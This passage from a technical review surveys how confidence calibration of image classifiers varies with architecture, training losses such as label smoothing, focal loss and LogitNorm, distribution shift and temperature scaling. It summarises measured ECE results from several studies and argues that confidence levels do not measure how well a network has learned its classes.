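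The theorem has different consequences for different readings of concept strength. A scaled-up noise image is not a typical example of anything, so confidence cannot measure typicality on such inputs. It may still reflect class evidence, because the largest logit moves far above the others only if features inside the network become extremely active. But on these inputs, very active features do not mean that the object is present.

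### Networks that escape the theorem

The theorem does not apply to some newer designs. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that layer normalisation is enough to exempt a network. It rescales each image's features to a standard average and spread, so the logits computed from them stay within fixed limits however large the input becomes. Transformers, which now compete with convolutional networks in image recognition, normally include it. Batch normalisation, which is common in ResNets, does not limit the logits in this way, because it rescales with averages and spreads recorded from the training images, and an extreme input still produces extreme features.

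The theorem does not apply to a network with bounded logits. Such a network's confidence cannot get arbitrarily close to 1, but its maximum can still be high. If the largest possible gap between two logits is 10, a two-class network can reach a confidence of 0.99995 on noise.

Rashid and colleagues propose a stronger remedy called PreLoad, which adds one more class for inputs that belong to none of the others. An ordinary logit is a weighted sum of the features. The logit of the extra class is a weighted sum of their squares, with weights that are always positive:

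z_extra(x) = sum over j of u_j φ_j(x)² + b, with every u_j > 0

Because squares eventually outgrow the features themselves, the extra logit overtakes all the others as the features grow towards infinity. Rashid and colleagues prove that no original class can then approach full confidence, whatever the network's architecture. For ReLU networks they prove, under a condition like that of Hein and colleagues, that the extra class eventually has the highest probability along almost every ray.

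They tested this with noise images multiplied by 10,000 and noise images shifted by 10,000 in a random direction. For each network they set a threshold that accepted 95% of the test images, then counted how many of the distant inputs it also accepted. Ordinary networks accepted between 99.4% and 100% of them on all five datasets, and PreLoad accepted none. Adding an extra class with an ordinary logit was unreliable, accepting on average 20% of the multiplied noise images on CIFAR-10, with large differences between training runs. Outlier exposure, which trains a network to give even probabilities on a collection of unrelated images, accepted all of the distant inputs on CIFAR-10. A network can thus learn to give low confidence on the unfamiliar images in its training set and still give high confidence on inputs much further away.

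Another solution is to bring back the quantity that Bayes' rule cancels. Rashid and colleagues tested a method that fits a mixture of bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions to the network's features and rejects an image if its features are improbable under the mixture. It also accepted none of the distant inputs. But with a CIFAR-10 network, it accepted 38% of more realistic unfamiliar images, compared with 6% for PreLoad and 51% for an ordinary network's confidence. PreLoad's advantage on these images comes largely from training on 300,000 additional images from outside the known classes, since its proof covers only extremely distant inputs.

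## Measurements of calibration across architectures

Theorems about training can't determine how much a network's confidence will differ from its accuracy on new images, so researchers have measured the gap in successive generations of image classifiers. The leading networks of 2017 were overconfident, those of 2021 were close to calibrated, and the most accurate networks in a 2025 comparison were underconfident.

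### Overconfident residual networks

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. Guo and colleagues checked whether this still held for the leading convolutional networks of 2017, which they trained with the settings from each network's original paper. They also included LeNet, a five-layer network from 1998. The test sets, which included CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, contained new images from the same source as the training images.

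| Test images | Network | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet | 0.049 | 0.020 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-40 | 0.104 | 0.012 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110, stochastic depth | 0.127 | 0.010 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet-32 | 0.150 | 0.023 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 0.165 | 0.013 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet | 0.030 | 0.009 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 0.046 | 0.008 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 0.055 | 0.019 |
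| ImageNet | DenseNet-161 | 0.063 | 0.020 |
| SVHN | ResNet-152, stochastic depth | 0.004 | 0.002 |

A DenseNet passes each layer's output to all later layers in its block, a Wide ResNet has more filters per layer, and a network with stochastic depth skips random blocks during training. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet-110 was more accurate than LeNet, but its ECE was more than three times as high, an average gap of 16.5 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. The ResNet was well overconfident on average, while LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet's shortcut connections were not the cause, since Guo and colleagues also found miscalibration in networks without them, including some text classifiers.

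Calibration depends on the test images as much as on the network. The same ResNet-110 design had an ECE of 0.165 on 100 classes and 0.046 on ten. Confidence can't exceed 1, so a network that is overconfident throughout can't have an ECE above its error rate. The ResNet tested on SVHN's house numbers had an ECE near zero, but its error rate of 1.98% left little room for a larger one. Guo and colleagues note that its ratio of ECE to error was similar to that of other networks.

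In the last column, where each network had its own fitted temperature, the newer ResNet-110 was slightly better calibrated than the older LeNet. Most of LeNet's advantage therefore came from the overall scale of its logits, which one number can correct. Guo and colleagues also found that ECE shrank with a stronger penalty on the weights and grew with depth and width, which suggested that calibration would keep getting worse as networks grew.

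### Blurred and noisy photographs

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues measured how calibration changes when test images resemble the training images less closely. They trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, then distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. This gave 80 distorted versions of each test set, all with the original labels.

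The study compared an ordinary network with three alternatives. The first was the same network with a temperature fitted on undistorted images. The second was an ensemble, which averages the outputs of ten networks trained from different starting weights. The third used dropout, which switches off random units and averages the outputs over many runs. The table shows the median and 75th-percentile ECE across the 80 versions, where a higher ECE means worse calibration.

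| | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling still helped, but its ECE rose steeply as the distortion got stronger. A temperature fitted on clear photographs corrects the network's overconfidence on those photographs, but blur makes the network more overconfident. Calibration worsened least in the ensembles. Ovadia and colleagues tested whether this was only because ten networks have more weights than one, but single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or strong distortion. Ensembles of five networks gave most of the improvement.

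A change in the images can leave calibration unchanged. Dong, Jiang and Yang proved in *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) that calibration carries over exactly when, among the inputs that receive a given score, the average true probability is the same before and after the shift. In their example, the input is a single number x, and both the classifier's score and the true probability depend only on how far x is from zero. Moving most of the inputs from around −0.5 to around 0.5 changes which inputs are common. But a score of 0.75 still comes only from x = −1 and x = 1, where the true probability is 0.5, so the calibration error stays the same. The distortions broke this condition for Ovadia and colleagues' networks because accuracy fell faster than confidence.

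### Transformers and the first reversal

Two years later, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) published a much larger audit, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, which covered 180 models from 16 families. They tested the models on ImageNet, 75 distorted versions of it, and three other collections of images from its classes. ImageNetV2 contains new photographs gathered by the original procedure, ImageNet-R contains the paintings, toys and other renditions described earlier, and ImageNet-A contains photographs selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them.

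Some of the newest families did not use convolution. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and processes them with an architecture originally designed for text, and MLP-Mixer uses only fully connected layers. Both were very accurate and well calibrated. Of two ViTs compared, the smaller had an accuracy of 80.6% and an ECE of 0.010, and the larger had 88.2% and 0.017. Guo and colleagues' ResNet-152, by comparison, had an ECE of 0.055. BiT, a family of ResNets pretrained on large image collections, also did well. So did CLIP, which learned from images paired with text and classified ImageNet images using only the names of the classes, although it was less accurate.

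Minderer and colleagues found that neither network size nor the amount of pretraining data explained the change. Within most families, the larger networks were more accurate but slightly worse calibrated, and at equal accuracy ViTs were better calibrated than BiTs. To test the effect of data, they compared BiT networks pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images, then trained further on ImageNet. After temperature scaling, the ECE of a 50-layer BiT was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185, respectively. A 101-layer BiT had 0.0272, 0.0311 and 0.0236, with no consistent trend. More data consistently made the networks more accurate, so they had learned the classes better without any corresponding change in ECE.

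Longer pretraining on the same amount of data improved accuracy but slightly worsened calibration. For the 101-layer BiT, it reduced the error from 23.2% to 17.6% and raised the ECE from 0.019 to 0.028. Minderer and colleagues concluded that architecture was probably a major cause of the differences between model families. They speculated that removing convolution's built-in assumptions about spatial structure in images might help calibration, but did not test this separately.

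As images were distorted more, ECE also rose more slowly for the newer ViT and MLP-Mixer networks than for the other families. Under strong distortion, the effect of size reversed, and larger networks were better calibrated than smaller ones. The families that were best calibrated on ordinary photographs also tended to be best calibrated on the shifted collections. Ovadia and colleagues had found that good calibration on ordinary images usually did not carry over to shifted ones, but they had compared different methods applied to the same architecture, whereas Minderer and colleagues compared architectures.

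One family in the 2021 audit, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, was strongly underconfident. It was the only one trained with label smoothing, which takes a little probability away from the correct class in the training target and spreads it over all the classes. With 1,000 classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the target for a teapot photograph is about 0.90 for "teapot" instead of 1. A network that matched this target perfectly would give a confidence of only about 0.90 even if it were always right.

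These networks seemed to become better calibrated as the images got worse, because distortion pushed them towards overconfidence, which offset their underconfidence. Minderer and colleagues warned against taking this as a sign of good calibration, since such a network is only tuned to one level of distortion and is worse calibrated on clear images. They separately trained EfficientNets with different amounts of smoothing. After temperature scaling, those trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every strength of distortion.

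### Underconfidence and the second reversal

By 2025, underconfidence had been found beyond a single unusual family of networks. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer networks with three older ones. The newer ones were ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with design features borrowed from transformers, and BEiT and EVA, two transformers first trained to fill in hidden parts of images. The older ones were a ResNet-50, a ViT and the Swin Transformer.

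On ImageNet, the newer networks were more accurate but had higher calibration errors. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for the ViT. The reliability diagrams showed that the newer networks were right more often than their confidence implied. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and the ViT's to 0.021. The fitted temperature for an underconfident network is below 1, which raises its confidence.

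Hekler and colleagues then tested the networks on 95 distorted versions of ImageNet, and on ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A. The older networks became more overconfident as the distortion increased, as in the earlier studies. The newer ones became less accurate, but their expected calibration error (ECE) fell. On ImageNetV2, ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer networks and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones.

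Part of this improvement comes from the cancellation that Minderer and colleagues had warned about, and Hekler and colleagues give the same explanation. But the newer networks also moved less towards overconfidence than the older ones, and ConvNeXt was still underconfident on the most strongly distorted images. Even after recalibration removed their initial underconfidence, the newer networks had a lower ECE than the older ones under severe shifts.

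Recalibration sometimes made calibration worse. At the two highest strengths of distortion, temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 and 0.034. A temperature below 1 raises confidence to match the network's accuracy on clear photographs, so confidence is too high when distortion lowers accuracy. EVA's original, lower confidence was closer to its accuracy on the distorted images. For ConvNeXt, recalibration improved calibration on ImageNetV2 but worsened it on the harder ImageNet-A. It improved calibration on both datasets for the ResNet and the ViT, which were overconfident before recalibration.

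*TrustMix* (2026) fits a calibration correction on undistorted images and tests it at the highest strength of distortion, using networks that include a ResNet-152 and a ViT. Its method had the lowest ECE, or tied for it, in every setting, although some other methods had lower cross-entropy.

### Medical and satellite images

The reversal on ImageNet did not appear on medical images. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet, a ConvNeXt, a ViT and a BEiT, all pretrained on ImageNet, on four medical datasets: 780 breast ultrasound images, 5,586 chest X-rays of children, 10,015 close-up photographs of skin lesions and 109,309 retinal scans. The two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers on all four datasets.

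Hekler and colleagues suggest that convolution suits medical diagnosis because it responds to local patterns and to detail at several scales, but they did not test this explanation. They also distorted the skin photographs in 15 ways, some of which imitate faults in real clinical pictures, such as black corners. The ECE of every network rose with its error on these distorted images, including ConvNeXt and BEiT, whose ECE had fallen on distorted ImageNet photographs. This suggests that their unusual behaviour on ImageNet came from their training, particularly on huge collections of similar images, and not from their architecture.

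Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, carried out a similar audit on satellite and aerial images. They kept the internal weights of 16 networks fixed and trained only a new last layer on each of four classification datasets. Eight of the networks had been pretrained on satellite or aerial images and seven on ordinary photographs. The other was a baseline whose features are not learned.

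| Source of the features | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on satellite or aerial images | 84.7% | 0.034 |
| Pretraining on ordinary photographs | 83.9% | 0.038 |
| Random convolutional features | 73.9% | 0.039 |

The baseline was about ten percentage points less accurate than the others but almost equally well calibrated. A low ECE therefore did not show which networks had useful features for recognising forests or harbours.

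Lehmann and colleagues then added artificial clouds, sensor noise and motion blur. Average accuracy fell from 84% to 34% at the third of five cloud strengths, and to 15% at the fifth. At the third strength, every network but one had an ECE above 0.2. Almost all the networks became overconfident, so newer networks are not underconfident in general. Temperature scaling and ensembles could not compensate for the damage. An output layer based on Gaussian processes roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images.

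Under cloud, the networks pretrained on satellite images became more overconfident than those pretrained on photographs. On the two datasets where all networks received the same colour channels, both groups had an ECE of about 0.024 on clear images, but under the third strength of cloud it rose to 0.44 for the satellite group and 0.25 for the photograph group. Lehmann and colleagues found that clouds changed the satellite group's internal features less, although those features lost just as much useful information. The satellite group's confidence also barely depended on how far an image's features had moved. The researchers suggest that pretraining had taught these networks to ignore disturbances in the image, which would keep confidence high when it should fall. Their evidence is a set of correlations, which they treat as support for this hypothesis rather than proof of a cause.

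The ranking of the 16 networks by ECE on clear images was almost unrelated to their ranking under clouds. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.07. This is only weak evidence against Minderer and colleagues' finding that the best-calibrated families stay best, because 16 networks are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. Many of the satellite networks also had nearly the same ECE on clear images, so their order there may have been mostly chance.

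### Separating architecture from training

Most of these audits tested already trained networks that differ in many ways. ConvNeXt and the ResNet-50, for example, differ in their layers, pretraining images and training methods. Hekler and colleagues name all three as possible causes of the underconfidence, and note that separating them would require many new training runs.

Some recent results suggest that training affects calibration. *Auditing Routing Entropy as an Uncertainty Signal in Attention-Residual Transformers* (2026) reports on four transformers whose accuracy was between 13 and 18 percentage points above their average confidence. Transformers were among the best-calibrated networks in 2021, so the architecture alone can't explain this gap. All four were trained with label smoothing, mixup and CutMix, which soften the training targets. Mixup blends two images and their labels,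 and CutMix pastes a piece of one image into another and divides the label between them. The paper describes this combination as a known route to underconfidence. But the runs also included a loss term meant to reduce ECE, so they don't isolate the effect of the softened targets.

*OA-CutMix* (2026) comes closer to a controlled comparison. It corrects how CutMix divides the label to better reflect what the mixed image shows. With this change, average ECE fell from 0.088 to 0.033. Changing the training labels can thus change ECE by as much as the difference between ConvNeXt and the ViT.

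The main evidence that architecture affects calibration is the 2021 audit, in which model families still differed in calibration after temperature scaling and across very different amounts of pretraining data. Label smoothing mainly biases a model's overall confidence up or down. Temperature scaling removes any such bias, so that bias can't explain the remaining differences, but other differences in training could.

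A better test varies the architecture within a common framework. *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (2023) used a catalogue of networks that differ only in how a standard set of parts is connected or in how many channels each layer has. It evaluated 117,702 of these networks (39,234 designs on each of three datasets) and 11 vision transformers. According to Lehmann and colleagues, this study and the 2021 audit found that accuracy and calibration are linked mainly among high-performing networks, and that the link does not generalise from one dataset to another.

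### How far to trust an ECE value

Small differences in ECE can result from how it is estimated. Minderer and colleagues describe two opposing biases. Grouping predictions makes ECE too low when overconfidence and underconfidence within a group cancel out, as in the earlier example of ten predictions. Chance makes ECE too high because it counts any difference between confidence and accuracy as an error, and even a perfectly calibrated network usually won't be right on exactly 80% of a limited number of images to which it assigns a confidence of 0.8.

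They derive the size of the chance error for a version of ECE that squares each gap. In a group of n images it is

chance error = Var(C − A) / n

where C is the confidence and A is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. More groups mean fewer images in each, so the error grows. It is also smaller for accurate networks, because A varies less when nearly every answer is right.

The effect on ordinary ECE can be large compared with the values in these audits. Minderer and colleagues divided 40,000 test images into 100 groups of 400. If a perfectly calibrated network gives every image in a group a confidence of 0.8, its measured accuracy on that group will differ from 80% by about 1.6 percentage points on average. At a confidence of 0.99, the average difference is only about 0.4 points. Chance may therefore account for some of an ECE of 0.0185, and the difference between 0.0185 and 0.0182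 is not meaningful.

For temperature-scaled BiT networks, Minderer and colleagues found a nearly linear relationship between ECE and classification error, but whether ECE rose or fell with error depended on how many groups they used. They therefore recommend considering ECE together with accuracy, and they used squared error and cross-entropy, which need no groups, to confirm their main comparisons. Hekler and colleagues repeated their ImageNet comparison with 25 and 50 groups and got the same pattern. The large differences, such as 0.094 against 0.038, are therefore much more reliable than the small ones.

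As used in these studies, ECE also measures calibration only for the predicted class. Suppose a classifier gives many photographs 0.6 for "teapot", 0.3 for "coffee mug" and 0.1 for "soap dispenser". If 60% of them show teapots and the other 40% show soap dispensers, its top-class confidence is perfectly calibrated, although its output for "coffee mug" should be 0. Dong and colleagues distinguish this top-label calibration from two stricter kinds. Class-wise calibration requires the output for each class to match that class's frequency, and canonical calibration requires the whole list of outputs to match the frequencies of all the classes together.

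Averaging over classes is a further problem for measuring concept strength. A network might be overconfident about teapots and underconfident about mugs and still have a low ECE. Measuring how well it has learned "teapot" would require separate figures for teapots.

### Average confidence and the degree of learning

If confidence measured how well a network has learned its classes, networks that recognise new images better should be more confident on average. The audits mostly report accuracy and ECE, which are enough for a rough check. A network's average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE if it is overconfident in every group, or its accuracy minus its ECE if it is underconfident in every group. The table gives the resulting estimates for four networks, with a range for the larger ViT because the direction of its small error is unclear.

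| Network | Test images | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, stochastic depth (2017) | CIFAR-100 | about 73% | 0.127 | about 86% |
| ViT, in the 2025 comparison | ImageNet | 81.8% | 0.038 | about 86% |
| Larger ViT, in the 2021 audit | ImageNet | 88.2% | 0.017 | 87% to 90% |
| ConvNeXt, in the 2025 comparison | ImageNet | 86.2% | 0.094 | about 77% |

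ConvNeXt recognised more ImageNet photographs than the ViT it was compared with, yet its average confidence was about nine points lower. The ResNet was about as confident as that ViT, although it was less accurate on an easier-looking task with a tenth as many classes. ConvNeXt had the lowest average confidence of the four networks but the second-highest accuracy. Average confidence therefore doesn't track how much different networks have learned.

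Temperature scaling would bring each network's average confidence close to its accuracy, and ranking the networks by confidence would then be roughly right. But fitting the temperature requires labelled images, which already show how accurate the network is. The corrected confidence would reflect how well the network has learned only because it was fitted to a separate measurement of that learning.

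This leaves open whether a single network's confidence shows what it has and hasn't learned. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) tested this by training networks on broad classes using only some of their subtypes, then having them classify the missing subtypes. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 was 39.9 percentage points less accurate on the missing subtypes than on the familiar ones, but its confidence was only 12.4 points lower. For AlexNet, an older convolutional network, accuracy was 34.8 points lower and confidence 7.2 points lower.

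Confidence fell where the network had learned less, but the drop reflected less than a third of the gap in learning. Pretraining on ImageNet made confidence somewhat more responsive. It dropped by 14.5 points in pretrained networks and 11.2 points in networks trained from scratch, while the drop in accuracy was about the same. Confidence was also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones among the missing subtypes, as measured by AUROC. No single temperature can fix this, because the problem is how the scores rank the answers.

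## Experiments that change training or rescale the outputs

Comparing trained networks rarely shows what caused a difference in their calibration. Researchers can learn more by changing one thing at a time and measuring the effect on confidence and accuracy. Some experiments change how a network is trained, while others keep the trained network fixed and change only how its logits are converted to confidence scores.

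### Depth, width, normalisation and weight decay

Guo and colleagues trained ResNets of increasing depth on CIFAR-100 with 64 filters per layer, then trained 14-layer ResNets with increasing numbers of filters. Larger networks generally made fewer errors, but their ECE rose substantially, and even the smallest was somewhat miscalibrated. Adding batch normalisation to a six-layer convolutional network slightly improved its accuracy but worsened its calibration, at both low and high learning rates.

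They also varied weight decay, the penalty on large weights, in a ResNet-110. Accuracy was best at a moderate penalty, but calibration kept improving well past that point. The most accurate ImageNet networks of 2015 used about a tenth of the weight decay of earlier ones, which probably made their confidence scores less well calibrated.

Guo and colleagues do not claim to show what causes miscalibration. Adding depth increases a network's capacity, but it also makes the network fit the training images more closely and changes its accuracy. Excess capacity can't be the whole explanation, because Bai and colleagues proved that logistic regression is overconfident even with far more examples than parameters.

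### Fewer errors, worse probabilities

A training curve from the same study helps show how the problem arises. Guo and colleagues trained a ResNet-110 with stochastic depth on CIFAR-100, and cut the learning rate to a tenth after 250 passes through the images. Test error and test loss both dropped immediately. The test loss then rose for the rest of training as the network's probabilities got worse, even though it named more images correctly and its test error fell from 29% to 27%.

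The cause is the logit growth described earlier. Once the network labels almost every training image correctly, further training lowers the training loss mainly by enlarging the logits. The logits also grow on test images that the network labels incorrectly, which increases the loss on those images. The test loss can therefore rise even as the network makes fewer mistakes.

A network's accuracy can improve while its average loss rises, as an invented example shows. Suppose the network first classifies 71 of 100 test images correctly, giving the correct class a probability of 0.80 on those and 0.10 on the other 29, for an average loss of 0.83. Later it classifies 73 correctly, giving the correct class 0.97 on those but only 0.01 on the other 27, and the average loss rises to 1.27.

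### Softer targets and a gentler loss

If confidence grows because the loss rewards it, changing the loss should slow the growth. Label smoothing does this by changing the target. For K classes and a smoothing strength α, the target for class k is

target_k = (1 − α) × (1 if k is the correct class, otherwise 0) + α / K

In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) point out that label smoothing amounts to a weaker version of ordinary cross-entropy plus a term that pulls the outputs towards an even spread. With this term, very large logits increase the loss.

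Mixup softens the target only for its blended images, where full confidence in either class is a mistake.

Focal loss keeps the original target but gives less weight to images that the network already classifies well:

focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ × log p

Here p is the output for the correct class, and γ sets how strongly the loss is reduced for easy images. With γ = 2, the loss on the teapot photograph, which had a confidence of 0.94, is about 250 times smaller than under cross-entropy. If the photograph had shown the mug, which got an output of 0.05, the loss would have been only about 9% smaller. Raising an already high confidence therefore barely lowers this loss.

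With these changes, even a perfectly trained network would no longer output the true probabilities. If 70% of the images with a given appearance belong to the first of two classes, the output for that class that minimises the loss is 0.68 with label smoothing at α = 0.1, and about 0.58 with focal loss at γ = 2. Both losses push the outputs towards underconfidence, which can improve calibration by offsetting the overconfidence that comes from fitting the training set too closely. How well the two errors cancel depends on the network and the data.

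In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), mixup lowered the ECE of a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 from 0.041 to 0.030, and focal loss lowered it to 0.016. Each method lowered the ECE of a DenseNet from 0.030 to 0.014. But on the images that the network classified correctly, mixup and label smoothing widened the gap between confidence and accuracy. Part of the improvement in overall ECE came from lowering confidence on correct answers.

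### Logit normalisation

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, removed the reward for large logits altogether. They treat an image's logits as a vector with a direction and a length. The length ‖z‖, the square root of the sum of the squared logits, affects the confidence but not the predicted class. In an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, the average length grew throughout training for images of the known classes and for pictures of house numbers.

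Their method, LogitNorm, replaces each logit z_k in the training loss with

z_k / (τ ‖z‖)

where τ is a fixed constant. The new logits always have a length of 1/τ, so training can lower the loss only by changing their direction. The constant has to be small. With ten classes and τ = 1, the loss could never fall below 0.80, however well the network learned. For CIFAR-10, Wei and colleagues used τ = 0.04, which gives a length of 25.

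They then calculated confidence in the usual way, from the original logits.

| | Cross-entropy | LogitNorm |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 94.75% | 94.69% |
| Average length of the logits | 12.80 | 1.48 |
| ECE on CIFAR-10 | 0.032 | 0.670 |
| ECE on CIFAR-10 after temperature scaling | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| ECE on CIFAR-100 | 0.117 | 0.705 |
| ECE on CIFAR-100 after temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.017 |

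The network was right on almost 95% of images, so its ECE of 0.670 has to come mainly from underconfidence, and implies an average confidence of about 28%. Its confidence was this low because its logits were short. With ten classes, a logit vector of length 1.48 can't produce a confidence above about 35% on any image. The network trained with cross-entropy was right about equally often, but its average confidence was at least 91%.

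Judging by accuracy, the two networks had learned the ten classes about equally well, but their average confidences differed by more than 60 percentage points. The difference came from a division in the loss function. A single temperature for each network was then enough to calibrate both.

### Training methods from 2026

Researchers are still designing losses that calibrate a network as it learns, so that no extra labelled images are needed to fit a temperature afterwards. *Socrates Loss* (Gómez-Gálvez, Olenyi and colleagues, 2026) adds an output for "unknown" to the usual classes. Its loss penalizes the network when a wrong class has a higher probability than "unknown". It also gives less weight to easy images, as focal loss does, and blends each label with the network's earlier predictions to keep training stable.

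The table shows their ECE results with and without temperature scaling. In every row, the two losses gave accuracies within one percentage point of each other before rescaling. VGG-16 is an older 16-layer convolutional network, and Food-101 contains photographs of 101 dishes.

| Network and images | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy, rescaled | Socrates Loss | Socrates Loss, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
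| VGG-16, SVHN | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.025 | 0.069 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.091 | 0.047 | 0.044 | 0.083 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 0.132 | 0.030 | 0.035 | 0.094 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 0.102 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.072 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 0.164 | 0.018 | 0.041 | 0.101 |
| ResNet-34, Food-101 | 0.073 | 0.023 | 0.008 | 0.073 |

Socrates Loss does much better than raw cross-entropy in five of the six rows, but fitting a single number, the temperature, after training with cross-entropy achieves much of the same improvement. Compared with this temperature-scaled cross-entropy, Socrates Loss is clearly better only on Food-101, and it is clearly worse on SVHN and for the ViT.

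Temperature scaling also worsened the calibration of the networks trained with Socrates Loss in every row. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues say this is because temperature scaling was designed for overconfident networks. That can't be the full explanation, because a temperature below 1 raises confidence and has corrected underconfident networks such as ConvNeXt. They also found that fitting a separate factor for each class lowered the ECE of the VGG-16 on CIFAR-100 from 0.035 to 0.027, which suggests that its remaining calibration errors differed from class to class.

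According to Wei and colleagues, *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks* (Wang, Feng and Zhang, 2021) showed that penalties such as label smoothing and focal loss also leave less room for later rescaling to improve calibration. The label-smoothing results in the 2021 audit are consistent with this. LogitNorm is an exception, because its networks were much worse calibrated than ordinary ones before rescaling but slightly better calibrated afterwards.

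Dong and colleagues designed a loss to calibrate a classifier for a different kind of image from those it learned from, using unlabelled images of the new kind. An extra output layer estimates the class probabilities for each image, and the loss penalises any difference between the old and new images in the average estimate at a given score. Dong and colleagues contrast calibration with improving accuracy, and write that calibration "requires not learning new knowledge".

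### The argument from temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is the clearest example of calibrating a network without teaching it anything new. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023), in *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*, note that dividing the logits by T is equivalent to dividing the weights of the last layer by T. Two copies of a network that differ only in this factor compute the same features for every image, rank the classes in the same order and make the same mistakes. Their accuracy would be equal on any test set, but one might have an average confidence of 95% and the other 40%.

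The two copies differ greatly in confidence but give the same answer to every image, so neither has learned the classes better than the other. The absolute level of confidence therefore cannot measure how well a network has learned its classes. It also cannot measure how typical an image is or how strongly the features are active, because both copies receive the same images and have the same features.

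Clarté and colleagues propose using this freedom to choose the temperature at which average confidence equals the network's accuracy on held-out images, instead of the one that minimises cross-entropy. Exactly one temperature does this, because average confidence falls steadily as the temperature rises. The two rules gave very similar results on real photographs. For a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, for example, the temperatures were 1.79 and 1.73.

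Training produced the original scale of the logits, whereas the experimenter chose the others, so the original scale carries information about training, but not necessarily about how much the network learned. Clarté and colleagues fitted temperatures to four convolutional networks on CIFAR-100. Each network's temperature shows how far its original logits were from the scale at which its confidence best matches its accuracy.

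| Network | Error | Temperature that minimises cross-entropy | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 31.0% | 1.44 | 0.102 | 0.017 |
| ResNet-56 | 27.3% | 1.73 | 0.140 | 0.026 |
| VGG-19 | 26.4% | 2.14 | 0.199 | 0.053 |
| RepVGG-A2 | 22.5% | 1.07 | 0.053 | 0.046 |

The VGG-19 and the ResNet-56 had nearly the same error, but the VGG-19's logits needed considerably more shrinking. The RepVGG-A2 was the most accurate, and its logits needed hardly any. LogitNorm is a more extreme example because it changed the scale of the logits enormously while barely affecting accuracy.

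Guo and colleagues' tests of more flexible corrections count against another objection, that one number may be too crude and a better correction would have to draw on what the network has learned about each class. When they fitted a separate factor for every class, the factors came out almost equal, so the result was essentially temperature scaling. A correction that also mixed the logits of different classes had about 10,000 numbers to fit on CIFAR-100, with only 5,000 held-out images. It raised the ResNet-110's ECE from 0.165 to 0.255, whereas a single temperature, found in a fraction of a second, removed most of the error.

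So a shared scale accounted for most of the miscalibration in those networks. But a temperature barely improved the RepVGG-A2's calibration, and the networks trained with Socrates Loss benefited more from separate factors. The argument depends only on the fact that confidence can change while everything the network has learned stays the same, so it holds even where temperature scaling is a poor correction.

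### Whether the ranking of images survives

The argument does not settle whether the order of the scores is meaningful, since a network might still give higher confidence to images it recognises better.

Changing the temperature can even change how images rank by confidence if there are more than two classes, because confidence then depends on the gaps between the top class's logit and those of all the other classes. Suppose one photograph has the logits 5, 4 and −5, and another has 5, 3 and 3. Their confidences are 0.73 and 0.79. At a temperature of 2 they become 0.62 and 0.58, so the first photograph now ranks higher. Which photograph the network recognises more strongly therefore depends on the temperature someone chooses.

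In practice, these reversals seem to matter little for failure prediction, the task of telling right answers from wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues found that temperatures fitted on held-out images made failure prediction slightly worse. Even when they used the test images to choose the best possible temperature, the gain was negligible.

The ranking does carry information. The table gives the AUROC for failure prediction in their experiments. ConvMixer is a more recent convolutional network.

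| Network and images | Ordinary training | Focal loss | Mixup | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 0.908 | 0.907 | 0.869 | 0.819 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.932 | 0.919 | 0.912 | 0.853 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.929 | 0.923 | 0.912 | 0.845 |
| ConvMixer, CIFAR-10 | 0.920 | 0.913 | 0.903 | 0.860 |
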